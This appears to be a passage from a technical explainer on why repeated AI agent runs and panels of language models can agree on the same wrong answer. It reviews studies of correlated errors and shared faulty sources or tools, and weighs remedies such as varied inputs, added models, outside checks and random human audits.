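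| Models | Questions | Simulated agreement as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | GPQA | 81–93% |
| GPT-4.1 family | AIME | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight models | GPQA | 100–101% |
| Five open-weight models | AIME | 101–106% |

For the open-weight models, a preference on each question explains all of the wrong agreement. (The figures above 100% come from a small bias in estimating preferences from only three other batches.) For GPT-4.1, something else seems to contribute, especially on AIME.

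The difference may have little to do with the models. The GPT-4.1 samples came from Ding's course participants, who each wrote their own prompts, while Zhang and colleagues sampled the open-weight models themselves with fixed settings. Because model family and collection method changed together, their effects can't be separated in this data.

Differences between prompts could produce such a remainder on their own. Suppose that half of the prompts lead a model to answer 95 in nine samples out of ten and 130 in the tenth, and that the other half do the reverse. Within each batch, 90% of the samples agree. Pooled over many batches, the two answers are equally common, so a simulation that draws 50 independent votes from the pool would produce agreement of only about 56%. That is 62% of the actual 90%, even though no sample influenced another. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary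 between batches, their simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the data contained, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Some consensus is also less stable than it looks. For GPT-4.1 mini, pairs of batches on the same question had different winning answers 40% of the time on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a GPQA batch agreed, the winning answer changed in 17% of pairs. If differences between prompts caused these changes, asking the question another way would expose some confident errors that more samples from the same prompt would miss.

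### Whether better models have the same problem

The mistakes that remain as models become more accurate may be harder to catch. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

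Agreement can be more reliable in a larger model even when a unanimity rule catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that a small model makes 40 errors in 100 questions and a larger one makes 20, and that 10 of each model's errors are self-consistent. The share of errors that the rule accepts doubles, from 25% to 50%. But if the larger model is also unanimously right on 70 questions, compared with 40 for the small one, the error rate among accepted answers falls from 20% to 12.5%. This pattern fits Mehta's finding that errors with consistent actions made up a larger share of Claude's errors than of Llama's.

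Tan and colleagues also tested ways to detect the two kinds of error. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and both sets of questions.

| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
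| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to do worse on self-consistent errors, because the samples agree by definition, so their entropy is as low as it can be and no correct answer can score lower. The other three rows are more informative, because those methods do not rely on agreement and still did worse on these errors. The trained classifier did best, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

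### Errors that different models share

A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the HELM leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%.

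Models from the same company shared more errors, by 7 points on the HuggingFace questions and 2 on HELM, and a shared architecture added 8 points on HuggingFace. Choosing a model from another company is therefore sensible, but it removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models shared more errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, since good models that all gave the right answer would all be marked wrong.

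Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the two studies measure overlap differently. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right. If a second model fails on a fifth of the first model's self-consistent errors and gives the same wrong answer on half of those, the overlap is 50% by Kim and colleagues' measure and 10% by Tan and colleagues'. An operator who wants to know how often a second model would miss an error needs the latter, but the 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models on short factual questions.

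*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On some of these, all the models chose the same wrong option, while on others their choices agreed barely more than random guesses would.

### Causes outside the model

An agent's instructions and tools can lead every run to the same wrong answer even when the model makes no mistake of its own.

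Ambiguous instructions are one reason runs agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a company tells its agent to refund 10% of the price when a delivery is late. The price is 1,000 euros before tax and 1,200 with tax. All five runs use the price with tax and return 120, but the company meant the price before tax, which gives a refund of 100. The model will probably interpret the instruction the same way every time, and the agreement score will not show that another reading was possible.

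A false source, such as the outdated contract, has the same effect. The closest measured evidence comes from a radiology study, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). It tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a report that a separate system had compiled from a curated radiology reference. For each question, every model got the same report.

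| | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models choosing the winning option | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the winning option was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions with at least 80% agreement but under 40% of models right | 1 | 3 |

The average model improved by seven points, yet the vote was right on four fewer questions. Most of the improvement came from models switching to an answer that the majority already had right, which cannot help the vote. The report increased agreement on the correct answer for 95 questions and on a wrong answer for 11. In the worst cases, the share of models that were right fell by 79 points.

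A difference of four questions could easily be chance. Some of the counts may also be unreliable, because the study's results include winning options with only 15% of the votes, which would require at least seven options. Farajiamiri and colleagues did not check whether the reports were misleading on the questions that went wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the winning option had a median of 97% of the votes when it was right and 59% when it was wrong.

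A broken tool can make every run wrong without producing an error message, as Khanbayov and Kurban report from their own work. Their program should have drawn about half of the charts with one plotting library and half with another. The second library's export script failed because a folder name contained a space, and the program switched to the first library without stopping. They ran their comparison on three separately generated datasets, and for every model the result reversed an earlier one. The agreement across datasets looked like confirmation, but all three had the same fault.

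Khanbayov and Kurban checked several other explanations before finding this one. The program had recorded each switch in its data files, but nothing read those records. After they fixed the script, the result reversed again for two of the three models and was a tie for the third. The lesson for operators is to treat silent fallbacks as failures. If a currency service is down and the invoice agent's tool returns a rate of 1, five matching answers are no evidence that the amount is right.

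A flawed test can mislead coding agents in a similar way. Suppose a program crashes when it exports a large file, and the only test checks that it no longer crashes. Five agents each submit a patch that catches the error and writes an empty file. All five patches pass, so a voting program that groups patches by test results will report full agreement on a fix that loses the customer's data.

The cause determines which remedy has a chance of working:

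| Cause of the shared error | Would another model disagree? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers a wrong answer | Often | Check the answer by another method |
| Ambiguous instruction | Sometimes | Ask the person who wrote it |
| False source | Only if it doubts the source | Compare with a second source |
| Broken tool | Rarely | Test the tool on a case with a known result |
| Flawed test | Its patch may differ but still pass | Write new tests from the bug report |

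### Changing the input

Showing the model the same information in a different form can expose errors that resampling repeats. In the chart experiments, Khanbayov and Kurban compared a vote over eight drawings of each chart with a vote over eight samples from a single drawing. For questions with numerical answers, they took the median across drawings instead of the most common answer.

| Model | One answer | Eight samples, one drawing | Eight drawings |
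|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Redrawing the charts added about five to six points over resampling with the same number of calls, while resampling hardly beat a single answer. Agreement across drawings also predicted correctness better than agreement across repeated samples, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 higher. The comparison is imperfectly matched because the models answered the redrawn charts at temperature zero and the repeated samples at 0.7.

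The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching the plotting library raised disagreement by 10 percentage points and changing the bar labels raised it by 4, while most other style changes had no detectable effect. An operator should therefore run a pilot to find which changes affect the agent's answers. For the invoice agent, these might include giving the contract as a scan in some runs and as text in others, or reordering the invoice lines.

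No one has shown that these gains carry over to agents. A change that alters the meaning or makes the task harder can also do harm. In Ding's experiment, the vote became less accurate after he shuffled the answer options. Changing the form of a document also doesn't correct false information in it.

### Adding different models

Liu tested whether different models help to choose an answer when a single model produces all the candidates. Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidate answers to each problem, and every selection method chose from those. A vote among the candidates was right on 65.4% of OlympiadBench problems. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four different models raised this to 72.6%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, but on GPQA it rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, a difference that could be chance. Part of the gain may come from panel members that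 were better than Qwen at some problems, although Liu reports that diversity still helped when the models had similar accuracy.

Liu also derives a formula for the chance that all $M$ models in a panel agree on the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all give that answer. Four models with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 all agree on a wrong answer on 0.2% of tasks if $s$ is 0.5, and on 2.1% if $s$ is 0.9.

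In Liu's tests, the runs agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. The last figure is probably too high for models of this generation. The panel's vote was right on only 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, so errors in reading or marking the answers may have created some of the apparent agreement. The general pattern is still plausible, because wrong answers vary more on open-ended questions.

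A large panel of models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An operator with enough labelled tasks to identify the best model would have scored higher by using only that model.

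The evidence supports adding one or two different models when the answers are open-ended and the model itself is the likely cause of error. The models should solve the task without seeing each other's work, and a disagreement between them is a good reason to escalate. If they all read the same contract database, their agreement is not evidence that the database is right.

### Checking against something outside the runs

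An outside check uses evidence that did not influence the votes. For example, a program can recalculate the refund from the signed contract, compare the delivery date with the carrier's records, or confirm that an exported file has the expected number of rows. The theorem's limit on detection does not apply to these checks, because they use information that is not in the outputs.

The best measured support in a working system comes from the recovery tests of IRIS, which accepted 20 wrong results with its checks off and none with them on. Those checks covered calculations whose properties a program could verify, whereas many business tasks can be only partly checked. A partial check can still greatly reduce errors. If 50 of 1,000 unanimous outputs are wrong and a check catches 60% of them with no false alarms, the error rate among accepted outputs falls from 5% to 2.1% (20 of 970).

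A check is more useful the more independent it is of the runs. A second program that reads the same outdated database will confirm the wrong refund, and a model that writes tests after reading a patch may repeat the patch's assumptions. Operators can test a check by planting known errors, such as a changed contract or a disabled currency service, and counting how many the check catches.

### Auditing what every run agreed to ignore

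Random audits by people who work from the original evidence are the most dependable way to learn how often a consensus is wrong. They measure the error rate whatever the cause of the errors, though they find only the errors in the sample. The previous section covered audits of accepted outputs. Agents that screen a large collection also need audits of the items that every run passed over, because nobody looks at those items again.

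Chang and Zhang illustrate this with three AI reviewers that nominate 200 of 1,000 papers for human experts, who accept 120. The organisers cannot use this acceptance rate to judge the 800 papers that no reviewer nominated. All or none of those could be acceptable, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good papers.

The overlap between reviewers narrows the range. Among the good papers that the third reviewer missed, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. Suppose that, among these papers, the second reviewer was at least as likely to find one that the first had found as one that the first had missed. Then all three reviewers missed at least $30 \times 30/6 = 150$ good papers. Together they found 120, which is at most 120 of 270, or 44%. The assumption would fail if the reviewers specialised in different subjects.

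An audit can estimate the number of missed papers without this assumption. If experts read a random 192 of the 800 remaining papers, they can estimate that number to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample does not have to grow when the organisers add reviewers, so they can compare the cost of the audit directly with that of a fourth reviewer. If the fourth reviewer works like the first three, it will add at most about 30 good papers.
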